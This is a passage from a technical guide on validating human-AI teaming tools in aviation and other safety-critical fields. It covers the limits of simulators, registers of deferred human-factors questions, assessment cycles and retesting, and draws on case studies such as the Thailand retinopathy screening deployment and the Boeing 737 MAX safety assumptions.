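The realism of a simulation also depends on how well it reproduces the workplace. The best-known example comes from medicine. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Thailand screens for it by photographing patients' eyes, but has few specialists to read the photographs. Google developed a deep-learning system to read them. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. The system's rate of missed disease was 23 percentage points lower than that of the programme's human graders, and its false-alarm rate was 2 percentage points higher.

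All of those photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to read. This was reasonable for a test of accuracy, but it excluded unclear photographs, which would be one of the main problems when the system was in use.

Google then worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health to send researchers to clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, as the company describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observation and interviews with nurses at eleven clinics. Many nurses took the photographs in rooms that they could not darken properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and held up the queue. Patients whose images were rejected could be referred to a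 distant hospital even though they might have had nothing wrong.

The US National Academies describe this case in *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs* (2022) and call the system unusable in the clinics. That is harsh, since the software still graded about four in five images, but the general criticism is fair. Developers did not have to evaluate medical AI systems in real workplaces, and few did.

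A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, supports the original accuracy figures. It followed the system prospectively in live screening and found that it performed about as well as retina specialists. The system was right 79.2% of the time when it reported disease, against 75.6% for the specialists, and 95.5% of the time when it reported none, against 92.4%. The margins of error overlap, so these figures don't show that the system was better. The study still warns anyone introducing such a system to take account of workflows and local conditions.

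A simulated clinic would probably not have helped, because its designers would have included the bright room and the slow connection only if they already knew about them. A few days in one real clinic would have revealed both. Such visits are inexpensive and need no working software, so teams have no reason to leave them until the last stage. Teams can also add what they see to the simulator, then test how staff cope when a third of the images fail or the connection drops for an hour.

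### What short trials miss

People in an experiment expect something to happen. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all from simulators, and found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a take-over in the experiment. The motorway drivers in the 2017 comparison had about 24 changes of control in 20 minutes. The researchers chose this rate to let the novelty wear off and give drivers a lot of experience in a short time, and it produced plenty of data. But a driver who changes control more than once a minute can't show how someone would respond to the first request in a month.

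Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and this can distort behaviour in both directions. People may take risks that they would avoid on a road, or respond slowly because a late response does no harm. Pipkorn considers this lower sense of risk one reason why simulator studies may overstate the harmful effects of automation. A team therefore can't assume that its simulator overstates the danger, or correct its results by a standard amount.

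The sessions are also too short for people to become tired or bored. De Winter and colleagues found that participants in take-over experiments drove for 50.9 minutes on average, including practice, and that half drove for 36 minutes or less. A night shift lasts many times longer. Fatigue and boredom may make real take-over times longer than the observed one to four seconds, while a sense of danger may make them shorter, and nobody has measured whether the two effects cancel out.

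Slower changes are even harder to catch. Complacency, in the human-factors sense, means checking a machine less and less because it is nearly always right. It grows with experience of that machine, so a better assistant may produce more of it. Skill loss happens when people stop practising a task that the machine has taken over. A controller who has let software order the arrivals for a year may be slower at doing it by hand, and may not know this until the software fails in busy traffic. A two-day trial tests controllers who have done the task by hand for their whole careers, when they are best able to correct the tool's mistakes.

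One remedy would be to run the simulation for months. If twelve controllers each spent one day a week in the simulator for half a year, that would take 312 working days away from real traffic, and many control centres currently have no one to spare. The team would also have to keep the AI model unchanged throughout, or it would end up with only a little evidence about each of several versions.

Such a trial could reveal complacency if failures were rare enough. Controllers would gain 26 days of experience with the tool, and the team could hold back the first serious miss until late in the trial. The trial would be much less useful for studying skill loss, because controllers would stay in practice by ordering arrivals by hand on their other working days. To lose the skill, they would have to work with the tool almost full time, which would make the simulator their main job.

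*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* takes a more conventional approach, placing realistic simulation with pilots or controllers at technology readiness levels 5 and 6 and treating the first 6 to 12 months of service as critical for monitoring. This is affordable, but complacency and skill loss then first appear among people handling real aircraft. A long simulation seems worth its cost for the few tools that fail rarely but dangerously and depend on a person to catch the failures. For other tools, a cheaper plan is to test controllers without the tool before it enters limited live use, then repeat the test with the same controllers every few months. If they become slower, the team will see it while the old way of working is still easy to restore.

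### Emergencies that only a simulator can stage

Despite these faults, simulators allow tests that would be unethical anywhere else. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason take-over researchers rely on simulators so heavily. No hospital can show a doctor a dangerous treatment recommendation for a real patient to see whether the doctor rejects it, and no airline can fail an engine on a passenger flight to see whether the crew follows bad advice from an assistant. Simulators are therefore usually the only source of evidence for a safety argument that has to cover such events.

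De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would allow the standard take-over experiment in a real car without extreme precautions, and ask why a manufacturer should then be allowed to sell the car to the public. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because an experimenter creates a hazard on purpose, whereas a manufacturer can argue that the car makes hazards rarer. But it does rule out dismissing the emergency as too unlikely to matter while also calling it too dangerous to test.

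Driving researchers can sometimes use a method between a simulator and real traffic, such as placing inflatable obstacles on a closed track or putting a hidden driver in the back seat, as the Volvo experiment did. The car moves like a real car, and the worst outcome is hitting a balloon or cone. Aviation and nuclear power have few equivalent methods for their most serious emergencies.

Simulators also test only the emergencies that someone thought to include. The National Academies stress that the events most likely to make an AI system fail often come from subtle interactions that its designers did not anticipate. Good performance on twelve scripted failures shows only that a crew can handle those twelve and perhaps similar ones.

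A team can still learn more from simulated emergencies by choosing questions suited to the simulator. Testing whether crews do better with or without the assistant in the same emergency requires only relative validity. When testing against a fixed limit, the team can leave a margin. If controllers have 15 seconds to respond and the simulator's times might be too short by a third, the team should require a response within 10 seconds in the simulator.

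The team should set the size of that margin from its own data, by comparing how quickly the same controllers answer routine alerts in the simulator and during limited live use. If the times differ by a fifth, there is no reason to expect a closer match in an emergency. Matching times would make the emergency results more believable but not certain, because fear and surprise may change behaviour in ways that routine work does not reveal. Few of the driving studies report this check, and regulators assessing a simulator's credibility have good reason to ask for it.

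## Which human-factors questions can wait for a more realistic test?

Testing a mock-up or an early prototype always leaves some questions about its users unanswered. A deferred question is one that the team assigns to a later stage. Deferring a question is reasonable when the current testbed cannot give a useful answer, a wrong guess would do little harm in the meantime, and someone has already planned the test that will answer it.

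### What a team has to ask, and when it can answer

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists 165 questions for teams that design AI assistants. Its author, Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, developed them in the HAIKU project. The questions cover eight areas, and 51 overlap with EASA's guidance. Many of the others concern matters outside EASA's current focus, such as staffing and users' skills.

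The table paraphrases an example question from each area and shows the technology readiness level (TRL) at which a team can usually start to answer it. For training and organisation, it gives the topic instead of a question.

| Area | Questions | Example | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do future users help to look for hazards? | TRL 1–2 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | If the AI hands out tasks, can the person refuse one? | TRL 1–2 |
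| Sense-making (what is happening, and why the AI responds as it does) | 44 | Can the user see which data the AI ignored? | TRL 1–2 in outline, TRL 3–4 in detail |
| Communication | 21 | Does the user know the limits of the AI's language ability? | TRL 3–4 |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? | TRL 3–4 |
| Errors and failures | 13 | Can the user check the system's true state on displays that the AI does not filter? | TRL 5–6 |
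| Competencies and training | 18 | What new skills and training users will need | TRL 7–9 |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Effects on staffing, acceptance and well-being | TRL 7–9 |

The published counts add up to 167, two more than the stated total. Training and organisation account for 43 of these, so a team with a prototype at TRL 5 should expect to leave about a quarter of the set open. The levels are only a guide. The paper recommends thinking about staffing early, even though it belongs to the last area, because it can be a "deal-breaker" for any project.

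Questions within one area can also need very different tests. One sense-making question is whether the AI gives uncertainty estimates on request. Anyone can answer that from the specification, so it is verification. Another is whether people can keep track of what the AI is doing and why during an emergency. That is validation, and it requires a simulated emergency. A team that sorts its questions only by area will postpone some that it could answer quickly and answer others too early, from a drawing.

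### Answered, not applicable, or to be decided

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a review team works through an earlier version of the set of requirements. A human-factors specialist leads the team, which also includes the designer, an AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the concept in a simulation or mock-up. For each requirement, the team decides whether the design meets it, whether it is irrelevant, or whether it is too soon to judge. If none of these applies, the design has to change.

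In the 2025 version, the team marks each question "yes", "no", "N/A" or "TBD" (to be decided) and gives a justification. The justification matters more than the label because "N/A" can mean that a question will never apply, such as a question about speech for a tool that will never use it. The 2025 paper also allows "not applicable—for now", and those questions must be revisited. If both kinds are marked only "N/A", a later team cannot tell which ones to reopen.

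One question in the 2024 review of HAIKU's runway assistant, for example, was whether anyone had evaluated the fatigue that comes from working with the AI for long periods. The team answered "N/A" because the tool required no sustained performance. That is true if controllers switch it on only for busy spells, but less obviously true if a tower leaves it running all day. The team should therefore record its assumption about how the tool will be used and reopen the question if the tower's plans change.

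A premature "yes" is worse, because people are unlikely to revisit a question that seems settled. For all three of HAIKU's main prototypes, the 2025 review answered "yes" when asked whether users trusted the AI without trusting it too much and learned to recognise its mistakes. Its justification was that pilots and controllers did not over-trust the tools because they knew the tools were prototypes, and that nobody had taught them to recognise faulty behaviour. The answer on recognising mistakes should therefore have been "no", and the answer on trust should have been "TBD", because users' caution towards a prototype may not last.

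The same review concluded that people could detect the AI's errors, because users had noticed some during simulations, mostly ones caused by faulty data. But this evidence leaves out any errors the users missed. To measure how often users catch errors, a team has to plant a known number of them and count how many go unnoticed.

### The startle assistant

HAIKU's cockpit assistant shows how much a review can leave open. It helps an airline pilot who is flying alone and has just been badly startled, for example by a lightning strike. Startle can disrupt a pilot's thinking for around 20 seconds. The assistant compares where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, and highlights any instrument that needs attention.

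The design team spent about a day going through the question set and identified 27 issues for possible design changes or for testing in a second round of simulation. Some were mainly about the display, such as how to show whether the assistant was on or off. Others needed testing with a pilot in a simulated emergency, including whether the assistant's highlighting would interfere with the aircraft's own alerts and whether a pilot who followed the highlighting from one instrument to the next would lose sight of the wider situation. The review also led the team to consider workload measures, which it had to choose before the second round to get any results from them.

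Many of the training and organisational questions had no answer yet, partly because airlines do not currently fly passengers with one pilot, so there is no existing job to compare the new one with. But it was clear from the start that removing a pilot from the cockpit would be a large organisational change, and airlines and pilots' unions will have views on it however well the highlighting works.

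An earlier postponement was easier to justify. The finished assistant is supposed to detect startle by itself, but Duchevet, Vo and colleagues explain in *FOCUS* that they had not yet built this function when five pilots first tried the prototype in an Airbus A320 simulator, so a hidden person did the detecting. The trial could therefore show how pilots responded once help arrived, but not whether the system would recognise a startled pilot or turn itself on when nothing was wrong. The team lost little by waiting, because the trial also collected the kind of data that a detector needs. Sensors recorded the pilots' heart activity, sweating and muscle tension, and cameras filmed their faces.

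### Keeping a list of what was set aside

Stroeve and colleagues apply a similar rule to certification objectives, which are what a regulator expects a developer to show. Assessors first consider every objective, then decide which ones apply given the level of automation, the type of AI, the areas of performance under study and the maturity of the design. They must list any objective they set aside, because it may become relevant in a later assessment.

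The list is most useful if it also records why the team set each objective aside, because the reason determines when to revisit the objective. If the design was immature, the team should revisit it at the next stage. If the objective did not apply at the tool's level of automation, the team needs to revisit it only if that level changes, which might happen in the middle of a stage. For example, objectives about shared work would apply as soon as designers let the runway assistant redivide tasks with the controller.

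Stroeve and colleagues' example shows why assessors need such a list. They assessed the runway assistant on seven of their ten areas of performance but left out security, although they say it is probably the area that most urgently needs better methods. That was reasonable in a demonstration of the method, but in a real project an unrecorded omission like this would be a serious gap.

The questions also change between assessments. Kirwan and colleagues listed 160 in 2024, and a web version now has 180. Stroeve and colleagues report that the runway assistant's designers answered 95 of the questions and left those on training and organisation for TRL 7–9. Stroeve and colleagues also want the "no" answers reviewed after TRL 6. The designers had not considered those requirements essential, because controllers constantly supervise the tool. That reasoning depends on controllers catching the tool's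 errors, which no one had tested.

### When waiting is justified

Neither the question set nor the listing rule says when a team is entitled to wait. The cases above suggest four things to ask:

1. Can the present testbed answer the question, even partly?
2. Will the design still be changeable when the answer arrives?
3. How much harm could a wrong guess do before then?
4. Is there a later test with a name, a budget and room for this question?

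Teams tend to treat the testbed as either able or unable to answer, but a partial answer can be worth paying for. Suppose the team's working assumption has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a test now would expose a wrong assumption with probability *r*. Let *E* be the cost of changing the design now and *L* the cost of changing it later. Leaving false alarms aside, a test now saves money on average if it costs less than

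*p* × *r* × (*L* − *E*).

With invented figures of *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5, *E* = €20,000 and *L* = €300,000, the limit is €28,000, so a €10,000 test would be worth running even though it misses half of all wrong assumptions. When a late change costs no more than an early one, the limit falls to zero and the team may as well wait. This is usually true of the wording of a training manual, but changing the division of work between person and machine almost always costs more later.

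The formula works only if the later test catches whatever the early one misses. Otherwise the fault reaches real traffic, where it can cause harm as well as expense, so the possible harm needs a separate question. A team can reduce that harm by choosing a pessimistic working assumption. If it doesn't know whether controllers will notice that the tool has failed, it can assume that they won't and add a warning. If that assumption is wrong, the result is one unnecessary warning.

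Teams can most easily overlook the last condition, because a plan to "test this in the simulator" sounds sufficient. Simulator time is scarce, so teams will probably drop a question without its own scenario when the schedule gets tight. Stroeve and colleagues estimate that the runway assistant's requirements review took six people one day, while its full simulation took eight people 90 days.

Something like this happened to the question of whether controllers would notice the runway assistant's errors. Between the assistant's two main simulations, a hazard review recommended adding scenarios in which it went wrong, either in a further simulation or in later training, but this did not commit the project to either. The next simulation took place in spring 2025 with eight controllers, and Stroeve and colleagues report that error detection had "yet to be tested".

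The startle assistant's team had a firmer plan for its simulator questions. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the European Commission's page on HAIKU, lists a plan for a second validation, with objectives, measures and a schedule, and a report on the results, but no third round. HAIKU produced written guidance on training and future staffing, but any question that needed a test at TRL 7 had to wait for a project that did not yet exist. A research project can hardly avoid this, but its final report should describe such questions as unanswered and unfunded, because "deferred" suggests that someone is going to answer them.

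### Starting early on the hardest questions

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises starting early on anything novel, complex or critical to safety, which conflicts with waiting for a more realistic test. Whether a startled pilot will follow an AI's prompts is a question that meets all three criteria, but a cardboard cockpit cannot answer it. If teams postpone every question that their testbed cannot answer, they will postpone the ones that matter most for safety and spend the early stages on details such as colours and font sizes.

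The two positions are compatible if a team can start on a question early and finish it later. For anything novel, complex or critical to safety, the team should make a first attempt with whatever testbed it has, and defer only what remains. Duchevet and colleagues did this when they had a hidden person stand in for the startle detector. The runway team could have done the same by having someone feed controllers a few wrong orders in a trial years before the tool was ready for service.

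Early tests can produce false reassurance. A controller who catches every planted error in a quiet part-task simulation may miss the same errors on a busy shift, and people stop asking once a report contains a success. One protection is to count an early failure against the design but leave the question open after an early success. If controllers miss wrong orders when they have little else to do, they will probably miss them when they are busy, so the designers should act at once. This works only where the early test is easier than the real job. Participants who have barely used a clumsy prototype may do worse than trained staff would, so the team has to consider what made the test hard before it redesigns anything.

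### A sample register

The register below, including all its figures, is invented for illustration. It concerns the hypothetical alerting assistant for climbing aircraft. The team has finished its part-task simulation and is planning a full simulation with twelve controllers.

| Deferred question | Reason for waiting | Interim assumption | Target testbed | Pass criterion | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
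| When two alerts arrive together, do controllers deal with the more urgent one first? | The answer depends on calls and other traffic, which the part-task simulation leaves out | They take whichever is on top, so the display puts the more urgent alert there | Full simulation, with four pairs of alerts for each controller | More urgent alert first in at least 46 of 48 pairs | Human-factors lead |
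| Does a controller who takes over a shift know which alerts are still open? | Nobody has written the handover procedure | They do not, so open alerts stay on the screen until someone clears them | Full simulation, with a handover halfway through | All 12 incoming controllers name every open alert within 30 seconds | Control-room supervisor |
| Does a busy controller notice that alerts have stopped because a connection has failed? | Controllers noticed in the part-task simulation, but had little else to do | They do not, so the screen shows a warning when the connection drops | Full simulation, with the warning disabled and one unannounced failure for each controller | All 12 notice within 60 seconds | Safety engineer |
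| How much training do controllers need to recognise false alerts? | Nobody yet knows what mistakes the finished model will make | One day each, which the training budget already includes | Training trial before limited live use, with false alerts recorded in shadow mode | After one day, controllers reject at least 90% of false alerts and at most 2% of genuine ones | Training manager |

The entries on handover and failed connections come from concerns about the runway assistant. Kirwan and colleagues examined what could go wrong with it and found that a broken link between the AI and the display would leave the controller looking at an outdated order. They also recommended adding a short briefing about the assistant to the handover checklist.

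The failed connection is the most dangerous of the four, so the team has already run a first test of it. Controllers noticed the failure, but they had little else to do, so the team left the question open. Even if all twelve controllers notice it in the full simulation, the true rate of missing such a failure could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The team should therefore keep the warning in the finished design whatever the result.

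The training question can safely wait longest. The training trial takes place before limited live use begins, so a false alert cannot yet affect real traffic, and a course is easy to lengthen if the trial shows that controllers need more training. But if the employer cuts the trial to save money, the team can no longer justify leaving the question open, and the training manager has to find another test before any controller uses the tool with real aircraft.

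## How are postponed questions reviewed and closed?

After a team runs the test it planned for a postponed question, it compares the result with the criterion it set beforehand. It can then close the question, change the design, improve the test, or postpone the question again and say why. The team can reopen a closed question after the system enters service if the system or the work around it changes.

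### Reviewing the results

The hypothetical alerting assistant for climbing aircraft had four entries in its register of deferred questions. The team has now run its full simulation with twelve controllers. The results below are invented.

| Question | Criterion | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When two alerts arrive together, do controllers deal with the more urgent one first? | At least 46 of 48 pairs | 47 of 48 | Close |
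| Does a controller who takes over a shift know which alerts are still open? | All 12 name every open alert within 30 seconds | 9 of 12 | Change the design |
| Does a busy controller notice that alerts have stopped because a connection has failed? | All 12 notice within 60 seconds | All 12, but the radar picture flickered as the connection dropped | Improve the test |
| How much training do controllers need to recognise false alerts? | After one day, they reject at least 90% of false alerts and at most 2% of genuine ones | None yet, because shadow mode, which supplies the false alerts, started three months late | Postpone again |

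Closing the question about simultaneous alerts means only that the result met the criterion. Even if the 48 pairs were independent, controllers could be choosing the wrong alert in nearly one pair in ten, at 95% confidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells companies to allow a margin of error when they interpret validation results, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test. The register should therefore keep the result and the test conditions, so later readers can see how narrow the pass was.

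Any argument for a criterion lower than 46 correct pairs should have come before the test. If controllers had chosen correctly in 45, somebody would have argued that this was close enough, but it would still have been a failure. A team that changes its mind about the criterion after the test should record the failure, justify the new criterion and collect new data.

When the connection failed, controllers may have reacted to a flicker in the radar picture that real equipment would not produce. The result looks like a pass but provides little evidence for or against the design, so the team has to repair the simulator and run the scenario again. The NRC also recommends checking whether related measures agree, which can expose problems of this kind. For example, if controllers reported the failure within seconds but later said they had not been watching for alerts, the team should find out what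 they had noticed.

Postponing the training question again is reasonable because the delay has a new cause and the trial can still take place before live use. If the owner of a question keeps postponing it for the same reason, someone else should decide whether to pay for the test or delay the project. Just before live use, there is no safer test left to wait for, so the team must either answer the question or keep a safeguard that works whatever the answer is.

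### A seven-step assessment cycle

Reviewing questions one by one can miss conflicts between them. Stroeve and colleagues designed their assessment cycle to judge a whole design at once, across areas such as safety, human factors, liability and efficiency. It has seven steps:

1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria.
2. Describe the whole system, including people, procedures and assumptions.
3. List the conditions that can vary, from slow reactions to equipment failures.
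4. Build critical scenarios from those conditions.
5. Assess each area of performance in the scenarios.
6. Compare the combined results with the criteria.
7. If the results are too uncertain, improve the data or methods and return to step 5.

One critical scenario for the runway assistant begins with a wrong prediction of when an arriving aircraft will land. The tool moves a departure ahead of the arrival. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change as it flashes on the screen for ten seconds. Confused by the new order, the controller clears the departure late, and the arriving aircraft has to abandon its landing. Assessors can use this scenario to examine safety, human factors and liability.

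In step 6, assessors rate each area as "acceptable", "tolerable" or "unacceptable". Acceptable performance is good, tolerable performance is middling but may be worth accepting for benefits elsewhere, and unacceptable performance is too poor. If the evidence is not enough to choose between two ratings, assessors give both. They leave unassessed areas blank.

What happens next depends on the ratings:

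- If any area is clearly unacceptable, or too many are only tolerable without enough benefit in return, the design stays at its current readiness level and the designers change it.
- If every area is acceptable or tolerable and the trade-offs are reasonable, the design can move up a level. Assumptions behind the assessment can then become requirements. For example, if assessors assumed a certain failure rate for a data link, the real link must fail no more often than that.
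- If uncertainty prevents a verdict, the team gathers more information, extends its models or tries another method. When the uncertainty affects several scenarios and areas, it may redesign the system instead.

Redesigning a system can cost less than settling a postponed question about it, even if the system has not failed. For instance, adding an alarm for failed connections is probably cheaper than running hundreds of simulator sessions to find out how often controllers miss them.

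These rules stop a team from treating missing evidence as a pass, but they do not limit the number of tolerable ratings. A team that sets this limit after seeing the ratings is in effect moving its own pass mark. It would do better to decide in step 1 which areas must be fully acceptable.

Stroeve and colleagues illustrated the cycle with two stages of the runway assistant's design. At the earlier stage, the evidence was so limited that five areas received all three ratings at once. By the later stage, they could rule out "unacceptable" for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability, but not for responsibility or liability. Any of the seven areas could still be only tolerable. They concluded that the tool was not ready for TRL 7, which would mean testing it in a working tower.

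The tool needed both design changes and better tests. Its developers accepted advice to make changes in the aircraft sequence more conspicuous, give explanations sooner and show how certain the tool was. They also agreed to consider adapting the sequence to each controller's style, although Stroeve and colleagues warned that this could reduce safety and increase liability. To improve the tests, Stroeve and colleagues proposed inserting wrong sequences into a full simulation and checking predicted landing times against real flights, including flights by military aircraft and flights in abnormal winds. They also suggested a computer model of the runway to estimate how often aircraft would enter it when they should not.

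The design changes should come before the tests with planted errors. Controllers may catch more wrong orders once they can see how certain the tool is, so results from the old display would soon be out of date.

### Recording and correcting discrepancies

When a result misses its criterion, as in the handover test, the team records a human engineering discrepancy, which is a mismatch between a design and what its users need. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, describe four activities the NRC expects: choosing operating conditions to test, verifying the design, validating the complete system and resolving discrepancies. In their summary, effective resolution eliminates the discrepancies before the plant or system starts operating. The NRC's 2012 review guide, NUREG-0711, is less strict and lets a company leave some discrepancies uncorrected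 if it documents good reasons.

The guide ranks discrepancies by their consequences. The company should correct any that could reduce the margin of safety below an acceptable level. This group includes any failure to meet a pass/fail criterion in the final test, which the company must resolve before the design is accepted. It should also correct discrepancies with a lesser potential effect on safety unless it can justify leaving them. Faults that mainly make the plant harder to run also need attention. The company can use research, current practice or an engineering evaluation to justify leaving a discrepancy uncorrected.

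Small discrepancies can combine into a large one. Suppose the alerting assistant has small text, similar colours and a badly sorted list, and each adds 1.5 seconds to a controller's response. None seems worth a redesign on its own, but together they lengthen a 12-second response to 16.5 seconds when the controller has only 15. Several faults in one place can also have a common cause. If reviewers find a few wrong labels on a panel, they should probably check the rest.

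Validators usually describe the problem and leave the designers to solve it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says this keeps validators independent, since those who proposed a remedy would later have to judge their own idea. The people who watched the failure therefore have no direct say in fixing it, so their description has to be detailed. Reporting that three controllers failed the handover test helps a designer much less than reporting that all three read the list from the top and were interrupted before they reached the end. Stroeve and colleagues also have assessors tell the designers which features the good results depend on, so that fixing one problem does not damage something that works. In a small project that cannot keep the two groups apart, whoever proposes a remedy should at least not judge whether it worked.

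The NRC's general rule is to recheck a remedy with the method that found the problem. The handover problem appeared when real controllers changed shifts in a busy simulator, so the team has to stage another handover to test the new checklist, even if it looks complete on paper. The team should use different controllers, because the original twelve now know what to expect. If several remedies have changed the same display, the company may also need to validate the final version as a whole to check that the changes have not combined to create a new problem.

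Failed tests must stay in the record. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency treats them as part of the explanation for the final design, and they are also needed to interpret a later pass. If a design has a one-in-five chance of passing a test, and a team runs the test five times without improving it, the design has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Someone who sees only that pass will think the design is much better than it is.

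Stroeve and colleagues recommend keeping logs of hazards and human-factors issues throughout development, including how well each remedy worked. A team might hold a hazard review at level 4, repeat it at level 6 to see whether the remedies worked and identify new problems, and hold another before the system enters service. At the end, the NRC wants the company to check that it has dealt with every human-factors issue in its tracking system, and that the control room it built matches the one it validated.

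### When a design change requires a new test

Correcting one fault can invalidate an earlier successful test result elsewhere in the system. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore calls for a new test after each design change unless the change has no significant effect on performance or falls within the bounds of earlier tests.

Moving the alerting assistant's log files to another server would meet the first exception if it didn't change how the alerts looked or when they arrived. A version that never shows more than four open alerts would meet the second if controllers had already coped with one to six open alerts.

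A team can prepare for later changes by testing a wider range than it expects to need. But predicting what every change will do is difficult, and the agency's task group thought it might be more practical to show afterwards that a particular change had made no difference. If the earlier tests don't cover a change and the team can't show that it made no difference, the team can test only the changed feature.

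An AI model is harder to fit into this rule, because retraining can change its behaviour while the screen looks the same. When engineers retrain the alerting assistant on another year of traffic, the team can start without controllers by running the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and comparing their alerts. If the versions agree on all 10,000 independent climbs, the team can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 3 in 10,000. A centre that handles 500,000 climbs a year could still see up to 150 differences annually. Recorded flights also include few emergencies, so the team needs an extra set of rare and difficult cases.

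The versions will usually differ, because retraining is meant to change what the model does. The team then has to decide whether its earlier tests with controllers cover the new version. For questions about human behaviour, a better model can fall outside the tested range as easily as a worse one. Suppose false alerts fall from two an hour to one every five hours. The earlier tests covered only the higher rate, and controllers who see one or two false alerts in a whole shift may stop checking alerts.

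The type of mistake matters too. If the old version raised most of its false alerts for helicopters, controllers will have learned to distrust alerts about helicopters. A new version might make the same number of mistakes, but mainly about fast-climbing jets, and controllers might be unprepared for them. The comparison on recorded flights would show this shift. The team could then put the new mistakes into a short simulator test and update the training before release.

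Stroeve and colleagues exclude models that keep learning during operation, because these have no stable configuration to assess. Their cycle can handle a model that engineers retrain and then freeze, but each release is a design change. A team that releases updates monthly could not run a full simulation for each one, so it would have to release less often or test a wide enough range at the start to cover most updates.

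### The Boeing 737 MAX

Repeating a test does not help if the test leaves out the conditions that people will face. Boeing's assessment of its 737 MAX airliner is a well-documented example. The system involved was conventional automation, with no machine learning, but its safety depended on a person noticing and correcting a fault, as with many AI assistants.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five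 seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Ejere, killing 157. On both flights a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard, relying on preliminary findings about the accidents. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists four assumptions that Boeing had made:

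- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for the failure.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Partly because of them, Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet.

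Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw a wheel turn beside them, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause all this. On the accident flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, who had one problem to solve, the airline crews had several and had to work out which procedure came first.

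Boeing told the board that it had wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. That is a sensible aim for a part-task simulation, but it does not show how pilots would respond with other warnings going off, and the safety assessment did not treat that question as open. After deciding in March 2016 to revise MCAS, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again and kept the same classification, but its simulator tests still did not examine the combined effect of the alerts.

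The NTSB compared the assumptions with what happened on three flights. A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on the flight before the accident. They countered several of MCAS's stabiliser movements, then switched off the electric trim, the motor MCAS used to make them, and landed safely. The next crew faced more than 20 further movements in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, but the flight data suggest it was on again shortly before the crash.

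None of these responses, including that of the crew who landed, matched Boeing's assumptions. A more realistic simulation could therefore have missed the problem if a safe landing had been its only criterion. A criterion taken from the assumption, such as whether the crew stopped the movement the first time it happened, would have been more likely to expose it. When the NTSB published its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they concerned the gap between the assumptions and the crews' experience, and that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions.

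The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX with all the alerts that could accompany such a fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It wanted the same for other US-certified airliners and asked the FAA to notify regulators abroad. It also called for sound methods of testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The remaining two recommendations were for design standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem, and then a requirement to install those systems. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that methods for validating assumed human responses needed to improve.

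For the alerting assistant, the equivalent mistake would be to test a failed connection by turning off only the alerts. A real connection failure might also freeze the radar picture and set off an alarm elsewhere in the room. The simulation should start with the failed connection and let the effects follow.

### Reopening questions in service

After approval, the operator must check whether the earlier answers still hold. The NRC asks nuclear plants to monitor human performance from the first loading of fuel, but does not expect them to repeat the whole validation periodically. The monitoring should concentrate on the actions that matter most for safety and detect any decline before it becomes dangerous. Serious accidents are too rare to provide this information, so plants can observe crews during regular simulator training. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends using several sources,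 such as performance trends and interviews with operators.

For the alerting assistant, a monitoring plan might look like this. The figures are again invented.

| What the operator monitors | What reopens the question |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that controllers check | Less than 93% in any month |
| False alerts per hour at each position | More than 2 or fewer than 1 |
| Response to a failed connection, in yearly simulator training | Any controller takes longer than 60 seconds |
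| Model version, staffing and procedures | Any change that earlier tests do not cover |
| Incidents and reports from staff | Any event that contradicts a recorded assumption |

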